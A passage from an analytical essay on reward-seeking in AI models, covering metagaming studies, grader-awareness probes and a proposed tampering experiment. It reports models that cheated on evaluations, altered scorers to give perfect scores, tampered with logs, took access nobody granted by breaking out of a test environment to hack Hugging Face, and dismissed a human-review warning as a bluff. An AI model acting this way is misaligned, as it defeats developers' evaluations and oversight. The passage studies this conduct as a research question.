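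During later safety training, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model acquired better motives or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Researchers can also look for such thoughts inside a model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a summary of Anthropic's published tests, about 24% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. Højmark and colleagues cite a more telling result from the same tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well.

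*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test on versions of o3. The model receives instructions to give one kind of number and a hint that another kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model, which had undergone safety training. It sometimes did so even when the instructions included a warning that humans would review its reasoning, because it concluded the warning was a bluff.

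A commenter thought that only a model seeking reward in the current task would cheat so openly, since a schemer with long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that a schemer might have learned to chase scores automatically because this had always worked in training, or might correctly expect that a little cheating wouldn't delay its release. A reward-seeker and a schemer warrant very different levels of worry, and the researchers couldn't tell which they had in this case.

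### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, Fortune). Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

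Anthropic has reported smaller cases. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists two in which the model altered a scoring system to always give perfect scores.

In both companies' cases, the models acted on the scoring process, which goes further than exploiting a faulty test. The OpenAI agents also took access that nobody had given them. These cases still don't prove the takeover argument. An agent that seeks power to protect its reward must care about reward it will receive later, expect people to threaten that reward, and think stopping them is worth the risk. A model can exploit a faulty test without meeting any of these conditions, and like the dogs in Ringer's breeding example, it may not even know about the reward.

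Like Cohen and Hutter's agent in its sealed room, a model that cares only about its current score has no reason to guard anything once the score is final. But if the model isn't confined in the same way, it may still do harm before the task ends if that raises its score. The Hugging Face incident is an example of that danger, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted to control people afterwards.

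### Telling a habit from a goal

The sharpest dispute about these results is over how far they apply outside tests. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist accepts the findings of Højmark and colleagues and agrees that models in the recent hacking incidents were pursuing a score, but argues that the same models seem to behave quite differently in ordinary use. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, yet nostalgebraist uses Sol almost every day and can't recall seeing it cheat.

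The essay distinguishes *reflexes* that reward has instilled from *flexible pursuit of reward*. A reflex persists after it stops being useful. Claude Fable 5, for example, has verbal habits that some grader probably liked. It keeps using them with a user who hates them, even after correctly explaining why they don't work on that user. A model flexibly pursuing approval would try something else.

Nostalgebraist suspects that models start pursuing a high score flexibly when a task looks like a graded test. Models given a number to increase found loopholes and neglected everything else, but they produced something much closer to what nostalgebraist wanted when given the same criteria as guidance, with no score. These are one user's impressions, but the idea would be easy to test.

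One of the metagaming researchers replied that nostalgebraist was relying too heavily on personal experience, and that other users regularly see models cheat in everyday coding. Another commenter thought that ordinary helpfulness might also come from reward-seeking, because if graders are too complicated to outguess, being helpful may be the easiest way to score well. On that view, good behaviour in daily use isn't evidence against reward-seeking.

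The reflexes fit Turner's account, in which reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. The experiments with invented documents fit Cohen's account better, because the models learned something new about the grader and changed their behaviour to suit it, against the stated wishes of users and developers. But choosing quotation marks is very different from tampering, and none of these experiments tests whether a model would act to protect its reward from people.

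A more direct test would combine the swapped beliefs with an opportunity to tamper by a method the model had never practised. Different copies would learn different things about what tampering achieves, and all of them would know that the developers forbid it. If the models expected to succeed, their behaviour should depend on their motive:

| What the copy believes | Fixed habit of gaming | Pursuit of the current score | Pursuit of future reward |
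| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering raises its score | Tampers only if the task resembles its training | Tampers | Tampers |
| Tampering has no effect on its score | Behaves as before | Leaves the scorer alone | Leaves the scorer alone |
| Tampering raises its score, but people will later cut off its reward | Behaves as before | Tampers and ignores the people | Tampers and tries to stop them |

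The experiment could reveal a motive more easily than it could rule one out. A model that pursued future reward but expected to lose a conflict would behave well for now, like the waiting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe. It might also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they simply told models in the prompt what the grader wanted. The models still tended to follow the grader, but the late checkpoint showed no consistent increase over the early one. The researchers think this is because the late checkpoint spent more of its reasoning on what the test was for.
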